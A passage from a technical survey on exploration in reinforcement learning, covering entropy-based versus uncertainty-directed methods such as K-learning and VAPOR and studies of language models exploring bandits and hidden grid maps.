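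These percentages depend only on each route's expected reward, so they leave out epistemic uncertainty and are not the agent's beliefs about which route is better. An agent that knows both rewards exactly should be certain that the first route is better, yet the formula gives the second route 27%. Now suppose the agent has never tried the second route and thinks it pays either 2 or −2 with equal probability. The expected reward is still 0, so the formula again gives 27%, although there is now a 50% chance that the second route is better. O'Donoghue and colleagues raise this objection for fully observed environments and note that partial observability does not change it.

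### One untested action

Their smallest example has N actions and no states to move between. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 either always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal probability. The agent does not know which, but can find out by trying action 2 once. Every other action pays 0.999.

If there are more than six episodes, the best plan is to try action 2 first. This has no regret if the reward is 2 and a one-time regret of 3 if the reward is −2, so the average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling has an average regret of 2, because half the time it draws the hypothesis that action 2 is bad, takes action 1 and learns nothing.

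Soft Q-learning values action 2 at its expected reward of 0. With ten actions and α = 0.1, it tries action 2 about once in 200,000 episodes. An ε-greedy agent that acts at random 10% of the time would try it once in 100. Raising α helps, but even a completely random agent needs N episodes on average to try action 2, so the regret of soft Q-learning grows at least in proportion to N.

The entropy bonus doesn't help the agent find hidden rewards because it is the same whichever action the agent adds. A policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 3 with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Replacing action 3 with action 2 leaves the entropy unchanged but lowers the expected reward by about 0.1. The maximum-entropy objective therefore favours action 3, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

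### DeepSea

DeepSea tests the same weakness over many steps. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N × N grid. At each step, it moves down one row and one column left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty. The only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right at every step.

With 20 moves, a uniform policy succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. An agent that has not yet found the reward has only learned that moving right carries a penalty, so a soft policy does slightly worse. If the penalty is 0.0005 per move and α is 0.01, the agent moves right 48.75% of the time and succeeds about once in 1.7 million episodes. A larger α brings the success rate closer to that of the uniform policy but never above it.

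O'Donoghue and colleagues measured how long Thompson sampling, K-learning and soft Q-learning took to learn DeepSea as the grid grew. The first two scaled well to large grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same when they replaced tables of values with small neural networks and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks. They had tuned soft Q-learning's α for DeepSea, and this value was too high for some simpler tasks with more actions, where the agent acted at random too often.

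### K-learning

K-learning keeps the exponential form of the soft policy but changes the values it uses. O'Donoghue introduced the method in 2018, and the 2020 paper derives it by correcting the inference argument. K-learning averages exp(Q/α) over all the values the agent believes Q might have, where soft Q-learning uses only a best estimate. The exponential gives more weight to high values than to low ones, so uncertainty raises an action's value. With α = 0.1, the untested action above has a value of 0.1 × log(½e²⁰ + ½e⁻²⁰), or 1.93, instead of 0. An agent with ten actions then picks it 99.9% of the time. Once the agent has seen the result, the uncertainty disappears, and the best setting of α falls to zero.

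For an environment with many states, K-learning uses

K(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + σ²/(2α n(s, a)) + E[V(s′)],

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(K(s, a)/α),

where r̄ is the estimated mean reward, n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and σ is a constant. With σ = 1 and α = 0.5, the bonus is 1/n, so it falls from 1 after one try to 0.01 after a hundred. V(s′) includes the bonuses available later on, which makes an early move right in DeepSea attractive if it leads towards squares the agent has rarely visited. O'Donoghue and colleagues give a regret bound for K-learning that matches the best one then known for Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

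*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) turns K-learning into an actor-critic method for neural networks. The policy maximises the sum of reward, an uncertainty bonus of σ²/(2α), and α times its entropy, while a second update adjusts α to minimise that sum. For a given entropy H, the sum is smallest at α = σ/√(2H), so α falls as the agent learns and its uncertainty σ shrinks. Soft actor-critic instead adjusts α automatically to meet a fixed entropy target, regardless of what the agent knows.

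O'Donoghue compared four agents on DeepSea for 100,000 episodes each. An ordinary actor-critic agent reached a depth of only about 14. With a simple uncertainty bonus added to its reward, it reached about 50, roughly the same as a neural-network approximation of Thompson sampling. The K-learning agent solved grids up to depth 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly with the square of the depth. At depth 250, 99 of 100 runs reached the goal within a million episodes, where a uniform policy would need about 10⁷⁵. The ordinary agent had no entropy bonus on DeepSea, but it did have one when O'Donoghue tested the agents on 57 Atari video games. There, the K-learning agent matched the ordinary agent's best median score with about 1.8 times fewer frames.

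### Committing to a whole path

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows that an agent can have correct beliefs about every action and still explore badly. In its example, an agent moves along a chain of L states whose last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. At each state, the agent can continue for a tiny negative reward or leave for zero reward. Continuing has a one-half probability of being the right choice at each state, so an agent that chooses independently at each step according to this probability continues only half the time. It needs on the order of 2ᴸ episodes to reach the end, as does soft Q-learning.

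Continuing a few times and then leaving cannot be optimal under either hypothesis. If the last state gives a reward of 1, the agent should go all the way, and otherwise it should leave immediately. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the optimal policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. An agent that uses this probability chooses at the start, with equal probability, to leave or to go to the end, so it takes two episodes on average to reach the end. Thompson sampling achieves the same by keeping one hypothesis for the whole episode.

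The exact probability is usually intractable, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with a method called VAPOR. If λ(s, a) is the probability of reaching s and taking a, VAPOR chooses the λ that maximises

Σ λ(s, a) [r̄(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))].

The second term in the brackets acts as an entropy bonus, but it differs from soft actor-critic's in two ways. It measures visitation entropy over state-action pairs, so the agent is rewarded for reaching different states. It also weights each pair by the agent's uncertainty σ about it, so variety among familiar options adds no bonus. K-learning is close to a special case in which every pair has the same α.

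VAPOR reaches the end of the chain in the first episode, and it learned large DeepSea grids faster than K-learning or Thompson sampling. Visitation entropy is hard to optimise with neural networks, so Tarbouriech and colleagues used a simpler version for the Atari games, with an uncertainty bonus and uncertainty-weighted policy entropy. It matched the peak score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two-thirds as many frames.

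### Measuring uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

All these methods need a reliable measure of uncertainty. Counting visits works in a small grid, but a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) examines why neural-network estimates of uncertainty remain unreliable. One common technique adds the outputs of two networks, one fixed and random, and trains the other to cancel it wherever the agent has data. The size of the remaining sum indicates how unfamiliar a state is.

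Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this can fail in three ways. The cancellation can spread to states the agent has never visited, so they look familiar. The random outputs can add noise to the estimates of future reward. Finally, the most informative places change as the agent learns, so the networks must keep adapting, and they gradually lose the ability to do so. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, more and more of the network's units became inactive until exploration stalled. Their method, DEVOTE, addresses these failures with separate networks for reward and uncertainty, periodic partial resets, and a random function chosen so that uncertainty grows with distance from the data. It reached more new states and earned higher returns on difficult control tasks than the exploration methods they compared it with.

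Adding an uncertainty bonus to a poor reward estimate leaves the poor estimate in place. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) instead shifts weight from the estimated reward to the uncertainty when the agent knows little, and back again as it learns. This method performed well on DeepSea, but Thompson sampling scaled poorly in the same paper's experiments, in contrast to the 2020 results. Ma and Lee suggest that Thompson sampling drew new hypotheses too often, causing unnecessary exploration near the end of learning.

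### The case for keeping entropy

The objection is to entropy as a search method, and entropy has other uses. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that maximum-entropy methods perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck and are easy to implement with neural networks. Softmax randomness can also help with search. *Count Counts* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, derives the entropy bonus as a refined form of ε-greedy exploration, in which alternatives that look better get more of the random tries. This is an improvement when the estimates are informative, but in the problem with one untested action, it makes the agent avoid the only action worth exploring.

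Ahmed and colleagues used a grid experiment with exact gradients to show that the optimisation benefit does not depend on exploration. They found a sharp valley of poor policies on the straight line between the policies for the lesser and the better reward. When they added entropy, making the policies more random, a path across the valley appeared.

Robustness is harder to combine with uncertainty-directed exploration. Eysenbach and Levine proved that their robustness guarantee covers a wider range of changes when the policy has higher entropy, and they stress that robustness requires a fairly large α. K-learning lowers α towards zero as the agent becomes certain, which would remove this protection from the finished policy. A designer who wants both can use a separate term for each. DEVOTE partly does this by giving its policies an ordinary entropy term, with its own α, alongside the uncertainty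 bonus.

### Agents that start with prior knowledge

A uniform policy is the worst case for random search, and a pretrained language model is far from uniform. If a model makes each of 20 necessary choices with probability 0.9, it succeeds in about one attempt in eight. But if it gives one of those choices a probability of 0.001 instead, it succeeds in about one attempt in 7,400.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures how much prior knowledge helps models that write a single response and receive a reward. Its coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of giving a response to the pretrained model's. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001 for a correct proof, the ratio is 500. A standard method that only samples from the current model needs a number of rewards at least proportional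 to this coefficient, up to a limit set by the KL penalty. A method with an exploration bonus can avoid that dependence.

Poor coverage still increases the computation needed. Foster and colleagues proved that, up to the same limit, any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the coefficient. Their own algorithm draws many samples but requests rewards for only a few of them, which helps when each reward requires a human judge or a slow proof checker. The proofs assume a simplified model in which training adjusts only a linear layer, and they don't cover agents that must search for hidden information during an episode.

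Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, tested prior knowledge in that kind of search. They implemented Thompson sampling with three prompted models. One draws a hypothesis, another acts on it for an episode, and the third updates a written summary of what the agent knows. On a lock with 720 possible codes, this agent found the code with less regret than other language-model agents, although none of its prompts included an instruction to explore.

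In a customer-service task, the agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem. GPT-4o first wrote a list of likely causes with a probability for each. The true cause was sometimes missing from the list, so the agent could not consider it. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true cause, but still let GPT-4o decide its probability, the agent far outperformed the others.

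Ma and Lee proved a related result for their own method. If there are two actions and the agent's prior is confident in the wrong one, the agent can keep choosing it indefinitely because it has no uncertainty to resolve. An entropy bonus would help. If the agent believed the better action was worse by 0.5, a soft policy with α = 0.1 would still try it about once in 150 episodes, and the agent could then correct its mistake.

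## GPT-4 as a bandit player: exploration by prompt alone

K-learning and posterior sampling explore because their designers built uncertainty into the algorithms. A language model with fixed weights has only its earlier training and its prompt to guide it. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these are enough for a model to explore by having three models play multi-armed bandits. The models learned about the levers, or arms, only from their prompts, which a program updated after every round.

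### The 2024 experiment

The main bandit had five arms. The best paid 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built the prompt from five two-way choices, which gives 2⁵ = 32 designs:

- the arms are buttons to press or advertisements to show;
- the wording is neutral or hints at the need to balance exploring and exploiting;
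- the history is a list of every round, or the number of plays and average reward of each arm;
- the model answers at once or reasons step by step first;
- the model names one arm or gives a probability for each.

They used temperatures of 0 and 1 for prompts that asked for one arm. Most games lasted 100 rounds. GPT-4 was expensive, so they tested it on only ten representative configurations, with ten games each.

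With so few games, luck can hide the difference between a good player and a bad one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two behaviours that predict poor results in longer games. One is suffix failure, in which the player never chooses the best arm in the second half of the game. More rounds will not help, because a player who never pulls an arm gets no new evidence about it.

A greedy player that first tries each arm once shows how this happens. In 35% of games, the best arm gives no reward on its first pull while at least one other arm does. The best arm's average then stays at zero, and the player never returns to it. Bad luck on later pulls adds more failures, and the measured failure rate was 48%.

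In a uniform-like failure, the player keeps choosing all arms about equally often and never settles on the better ones. The measure of this failure is the least-played arm's share of the rounds, multiplied by the number of arms. It equals 1 when every arm is played equally often and should fall as the game goes on.

The table gives results for 100-round games. The reward is the median over games, scaled so that always choosing the best arm averages 1 and never choosing it averages 0.

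| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness of play | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 0 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, gives probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning, gives probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
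| GPT-4, hint, averages and reinforced reasoning, temperature 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The basic prompt describes buttons in neutral wording, lists every round and asks GPT-4 to choose one arm without reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's, although half the games ended in suffix failure. In some games GPT-4 found the best arm early and stayed with it, and in the rest it hardly ever chose that arm. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, over 60% of 20 runs had suffix failures, and the average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

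Only the configuration in the last row avoided both failures. Its prompt combined the hint to explore, the per-arm averages and step-by-step reasoning, and ended with a reminder to reason. In 40 longer games of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3%, compared with 12% when the prompt listed every round instead of the averages. However, its median reward in those games was 0.54, below the greedy player's 0.60. Calling it a success therefore depends on the failure measures and what they predict for longer games.

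GPT-4 had little trouble with an easier bandit that had four arms and a gap of 0.5. In most configurations it played almost greedily, which usually works when the gap is large. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4, when explicitly instructed to explore, was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling on two-armed bandits with a gap of at least 0.4.

The successful prompt also relied on a program to calculate the average reward for each arm. This is easy with five arms, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a more complex environment may have no equally simple summary. For example, an agent searching a kitchen may open each drawer only once, leaving no repeated results to average.

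### Sampling temperature and α

Maximum-entropy training adjusts a model's weights to balance reward against entropy. When the weights are fixed, a designer can change only the prompt, the decoding settings and the surrounding program. Sampling temperature looks like a natural substitute for α because it appears in the same position in a very similar formula.

Suppose a model chooses arm a with probability p(a) at temperature 1. At temperature τ, the probability is proportional to p(a)^(1/τ), which is the same as exp(log p(a)/τ). The soft policy is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). The two formulas match if log p(a) replaces Q(a) and τ replaces α, so sampling at temperature τ maximises

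Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + τ H(π).

This is a maximum-entropy objective with the model's own log-probability in place of the reward. Temperature acts like α only if differences between the model's log-probabilities are proportional to differences between the arms' values.

If a model gives two arms probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to about 0.91 and 0.09. The result is the same whether the second arm is nearly as good as the first or never pays, and whether the model has tried it 200 times or not at all. A soft policy with α = 0.1 would choose the second arm 48% of the time if its estimated reward were 0.01 lower than the first arm's, and 0.2% of the time if it were 0.6 lower. The soft policy therefore responds to estimated rewards, but neither method accounts for how often each arm has been tried.

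Temperature also acts on tokens, so raising it may change a model's reasoning without changing the arm it chooses. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives the opposite case, in which the commands "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but lead to different places.

Gurjar and colleagues measured the effect of temperature with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 500-round games. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, 90% of the games had suffix failures and the average regret was 90. At 1.0, 85% had suffix failures and the average regret was 87. At 1.5, there were no suffix failures and regret fell to 35, compared with 18 for UCB. A high temperature can therefore keep a model from committing too early, but it also produced more invalid answers, and the model kept choosing poor arms after it had enough evidence to drop them. Lowering the temperature from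 2 to 0 during the game gave a regret of 37, slightly worse than keeping it at 1.5.

Their own method, DORA, samples whole actions instead of individual tokens. The model lists several candidate actions, and a program scores each by the average and variance of its token log-probabilities. The program then samples an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), raising λ during the game to make play less random. Regret fell to 29, close to Thompson sampling's 26. The score still comes from the model's confidence, so rewards affect it only through the history in the prompt.

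### Asking for a distribution

The nearest prompted equivalent to a soft policy is to have the model write a probability for each arm and have a program sample an arm from those probabilities. This makes the entropy over executed actions explicit. The designer could instead prompt the model for an estimated payoff Q for each arm, choose α, and have the program calculate the probabilities as exp(Q/α)/Z.

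Language models are poor at random sampling, so the program has to make the draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for the distribution instead, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. Describing the distribution was easy here because the prompt contained the numbers, but the pattern also held for opinion surveys, where the model had to estimate the distribution. Asking once for the whole distribution produced an estimate about twice as close to the real survey results as combining the answers of 100 simulated respondents.

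On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, the log-probabilities of the two likeliest answers differed by more than 14 nats. Recovering a 70/30 split from a 14-nat gap would take a temperature near 17, but the API allows at most 2. They found the problem in base models too, but instruction tuning made it worse in all three model families they compared. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, recommends using an external random generator when a model's probabilities are hidden.

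In the 2024 bandit, a program correctly sampled an arm from the probabilities GPT-4 wrote, so GPT-4's poor performance came from the probabilities themselves. They prevented suffix failures but stayed too even across the arms. In 200-round games, the least-played arm's share of plays did not fall as evidence accumulated, whereas it fell under UCB and Thompson sampling.

A true soft policy with a fixed α would have a similar problem. With α = 0.1 and perfect knowledge of the payoffs, it would choose the best arm 65% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time, for as long as the game lasted. Its evenness would be about 0.44, between the two values GPT-4 reached. But GPT-4 chose the best arm far less than 65% of the time, so its probabilities were also less accurate. To stop exploring at the right time, either the model must narrow its distribution as it learns or the program must lower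 α.

Preparing the history better can help the model do this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite later experiments by Park and colleagues in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on the same five-arm bandit when responding with probabilities. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and adjusted each past result for how likely the model had been to choose that arm. Without the adjustment, GPT-4 played too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures.

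### Posterior sampling with prompted models

Arumugam and Griffiths also tested their three-model Thompson-sampling agent on the five-arm bandit. The agent started with a written summary that described every payoff rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each arm. After each pull, the model responsible for the summary revised the counts of successes and failures.

The temperature of the model that draws hypotheses strongly affected the agent's play. At temperature 1, the model often drew the highest payoff rate for the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent played greedily. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Griffiths ran only 20 games per setting, and they expected the greedy behaviour to hurt performance more in longer games.

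The poor sampling that Jang and colleagues measured is a likely explanation. After one success in two pulls, Thompson sampling should draw payoff rates with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A model that writes 0.5 nearly every time turns the method into greedy play. In a bandit, the program can draw the number itself. Language models are more useful for hypotheses that have no convenient formula, such as the cause of a customer's complaint.

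A more capable model can also make the same algorithm work better. In a small river-crossing task, the agent could collect a tiny reward by drifting downstream or a large one by swimming repeatedly against the current. GPT-4o could not keep its written record of the river accurate enough. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, the agent's regret was similar to that of conventional posterior sampling, but it made planning errors again when the river was longer.

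### Exploring and exploiting tested separately

A model can do poorly on a bandit task because it gathers too little evidence or because it misinterprets the evidence it has. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separately tests how well models gather evidence and how well they interpret it, and its 2026 version includes GPT-5 models.

To test exploitation, each model was given a complete history of results for five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes as the history grew longer and the averages came closer together, while GPT-5-mini made none. The 2024 failure was therefore partly due to misreading the history, which helps explain why per-arm averages helped GPT-4 so much. Changing the temperature had no significant effect.

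The models did worse when the best arm depended on a context, such as numbers on a screen or objects in a room. On a text-based version with a non-linear reward, a linear regression chose correctly about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o both did worse than that. On a linear version, GPT-4 with a code interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without one, but the interpreter made the experiment much slower and raised its cost from a few dollars to about $70.

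To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick a few promising candidates from a very large set, then ran UCB on those candidates for 1,000 rounds. In one task, the arms were 1,682 films and the rewards came from a user's ratings. With ten candidates from Mistral-7B, UCB collected an average reward of 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. In another task, GPT-4o read a paper's abstract and suggested titles, which were closer to the real title than titles retrieved from similar papers.

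This is a narrower kind of exploration than a bandit player needs. The language model used its prior knowledge to shorten the list of options, and UCB decided when to try each one. This split works because UCB cannot try every possible title, and a language model may not return to an option after a bad first result. It fails if the list has no good option, as happened when GPT-4o left out the true cause of a customer's problem.

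### Knowing and doing

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that a model can work out which arm to explore and then choose another. They asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. It identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose the arm with the highest score overall only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. A program that read the scores and chose the highest would avoid this error.

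The same behavior appeared without the UCB instructions. In 50-round games with ten arms, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried only 65% of the arms on average, and hardly any new ones after the first ten rounds. Without step-by-step reasoning, coverage fell to 25%. The two-billion-parameter model instead tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action earned low rewards.

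Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and the rewards they earned. The objective included a KL penalty but no entropy bonus. Regret fell for both models, and the smallest tried 12% more of the arms. Simple exploration aids helped more. An extra reward of 1 for each untried arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%, and making the 27-billion-parameter model try every arm once at the start brought its performance close to UCB's without any training. This suggests that the model could use evidence well once it was made to collect enough.

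Training can lower a model's average regret without improving its exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, using either examples of UCB play or reinforcement learning. The trained models matched UCB and Thompson sampling on average regret, even in games six times as long as those in training, but they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early. Some models rewarded for copying UCB beat it on average by giving up on arms after a few bad results. Because the models were trained on average reward, quick gains elsewhere outweighed occasional severe failures.

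### Bandit tests of newer models

The 2024 result no longer holds for all language models, but the successes are narrow. The 2026 tests include models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so they do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would play.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the game separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. The best possible player names the right button 67.8% of the time. The 46 human players averaged about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini.

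Longer reasoning reduced the success lost to poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and the success lost to poor choices of button by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as the human players, but every model chose buttons less well than they did. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently seems most likely to be biased, so the models' weakness was not the greed seen in the 2024 games. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence.

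*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) also found a limited benefit from reasoning, which raised models' uncertainty-directed exploration to human levels when payoff rates stayed fixed, but not when they changed over time. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues tested state-of-the-art models on three larger interactive tasks and found that they explored too little, often doing significantly worse than simple rules. Periodic summaries of the history helped there too.

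The closest follow-up to the 2024 success is *Semantic Bandits*, in which Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) adapted the successful prompt for Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and varied the names of three arms. In the condition without noise, a single pull revealed an arm's exact reward. Regret was scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15. With random strings as names, Qwen scored 0.15 or 0.16, Gemini 0.15, and OLMo between 0.29 and 0.47.

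They then labelled the worst arm "Highest" and the best "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's reached 1.00 in a clothing-recommendation version, meaning it chose the worst arm in every round. Gemini mostly resisted these labels, with a regret of at most 0.27 except when the names drew on its knowledge of clothes and weather, which raised it to 0.56. When the names matched the rewards, Qwen and OLMo did better than UCB because they hardly needed to explore. Prior knowledge that makes a language model efficient can also stop it from making even the two extra pulls that would show the knowledge is wrong.

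Austin and colleagues also tested the effect of the rewards' sign by comparing average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 with −25, −50 and −75. Subtracting 100 from every reward changes neither the best arm nor the probabilities of a soft policy, which depend only on the differences between rewards. However, the language models explored substantially more when the rewards were negative, and misleading names had much less effect.

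## Frontier models on hidden maps

Unlike a bandit player, an agent on a hidden map does not know all its options from the start. Each move determines what it can learn next, and it must keep track of where it has been. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, tested language models on such maps and counted each model's exploration and exploitation errors from its moves alone. The measure can therefore be used on commercial models, whose internal probabilities outsiders usually cannot see.

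### The grid and the task graph

The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid with obstacles. After each move it receives its coordinates, the directions open to it and a description of any task on its square. The frontier consists of the unvisited open squares next to those it has visited. The agent knows that it can enter these squares, but not what they contain.

The tasks form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each task to the tasks that depend on it and never loop back. Some tasks require all their prerequisites, and others require any one of them. The agent completes a task by standing on its square once its requirements are met. If it arrives too early, it has to come back later. Each map had four, six or eight tasks, including one goal, and the agent could make at most three moves per open square.

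Park and colleagues named the tasks with random codes such as D7UX. The codes give no hint of where a task is or what it requires, so the model has to rely on what it finds.

### When a step counts as an error

A task is ready when the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites, but has not yet gone back to complete it. At every step, the ready tasks and the frontier determine what the agent should do:

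| Situation | Right behaviour | An error counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Explore | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | Go to the goal | Exploitation error |
| Only other tasks are ready, and no frontier is left | Go to a ready task | Exploitation error |
| Only other tasks are ready, and some frontier is left | Either | Both |

The agent's targets are the squares it should head for. A step is an error if it neither reaches a target nor brings the agent closer to one. The last case allows both behaviours because the agent cannot know which is better without seeing the rest of the map.

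Distance alone does not catch an agent that wanders back and forth between two targets. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last entered a new square or completed a task. The score is the sum of three counts:

- the number of separate loops the agent has closed;
- the number of times it has crossed each connection between squares, beyond the second;
- the number of times it has visited each square, beyond the second.

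An efficient explorer may need to cross a connection twice, once to enter a dead end and once to leave it, but not a third time. When there are several targets, a step that raises the stale score is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

Suppose five squares, A to E, lie in a row. The agent has visited B, C and D, and has just entered D for the first time. No task is ready, so its targets are A and E. It should step to E, but instead it goes back and forth:

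| Step | Move | Closer to | Crossings of C–D | Stale score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D to C | A | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | C to D | E | 2 | 0 | No |
| 3 | D to C | A | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | C to D | E | 4 | 3 | Yes |

Step 3 is an exploration error because it crosses the same connection a third time. Step 4 crosses it again and visits D a third time. If the goal were ready at B, B would be the only target, and step 2 would already be an exploitation error because it leads away from B.

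The measure counts a step as an error only if no reasonable strategy would include it, so an agent can take a poor route without making any errors.

### Results for 13 models

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all at temperature 0. Each model played 27 episodes with each version of the prompt. The researchers divided exploration errors by the number of steps at which exploring was required or allowed, and did the same for exploitation errors.

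Models with fewer exploration errors succeeded more often. A linear fit on the logarithm of exploration error explained 94.7% of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), compared with 0.6% for exploitation error. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. An agent cannot reach the goal without finding the tasks that lead to it, and an agent that finds few tasks has few chances to make exploitation errors. Error rates also depend on the path each model takes, so Park and colleagues advise against ranking models by them alone.

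Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time. They spent a similar share of their steps exploring in the first half of an episode, but Gemini explored more in the second half. When two routes were equally long, Claude stayed on squares it had already visited, whereas Gemini kept entering new ones on its way to the goal.

This difference did not affect success on these maps, but it can matter in other tasks. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item a user was referring to in a conversation. Gemini 3 Flash searched more broadly and was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.7, which made fewer unnecessary searches.

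### Prompts, memory and meaningful names

GPT-4.1 made the fewest exploration errors and had its highest success rate when the prompt included a one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration. It made the fewest exploitation errors when the instruction was to prioritise exploitation.

Park and colleagues also had a program add a summary to every prompt, listing the visited squares, the frontier, the known obstacles and the tasks that were ready. The model could have worked all of this out from its earlier observations, but with the summary, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Exploitation errors also fell for both models. Much of the original failure therefore came from not keeping track of the map, just as GPT-4 had trouble keeping track of its results in the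 bandit games.

In a smaller test with 20 episodes per condition, they replaced the codes with the names of ingredients and steps in a pasta recipe. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, with more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. The familiar names helped GPT-4.1 search, but they seem to have made Gemini rely too much on information it already had.

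### Exploring without randomness

At temperature 0, a model always writes its most probable next token. Apart from small differences in computation, the same history then leads to the same move, so the entropy over executed actions is zero. Two models still explored well enough to solve every map. An agent can therefore explore deliberately, choosing a move because of what it does not yet know, whereas random exploration varies the agent's moves whether or not there is anything left to learn.

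In a corridor of 20 squares, an agent that starts at one end and always steps to an unvisited square reaches the other end in 19 moves. An agent that chooses at random between the available directions needs 19², or 361, moves on average, and the limit on Park and colleagues' maps would be 60. The first agent is deterministic, so its policy entropy is zero at every step. But it visits each square once, so its visitation entropy, which measures how widely it spreads over the squares, is log 20, or 3.0 nats.

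In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), a simple program that always went to the nearest frontier room found a hidden coin in every run, but language-model planners needed fewer attempts.

Sampling at a higher temperature does not guarantee exploration. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine models on partly hidden grids, with the temperature set to 0.8 where possible. Some models tended to move up or right, which could trap them in loops.

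Two caveats apply to the temperature-0 result. Sandfuchs and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini either does not offer the temperature setting or ignores it, and the same may be true of the GPT-5.4 models Park and colleagues tested. The result also applies only to models that have finished training, since GRPO needs varied attempts during training.

### Larger and less predictable worlds

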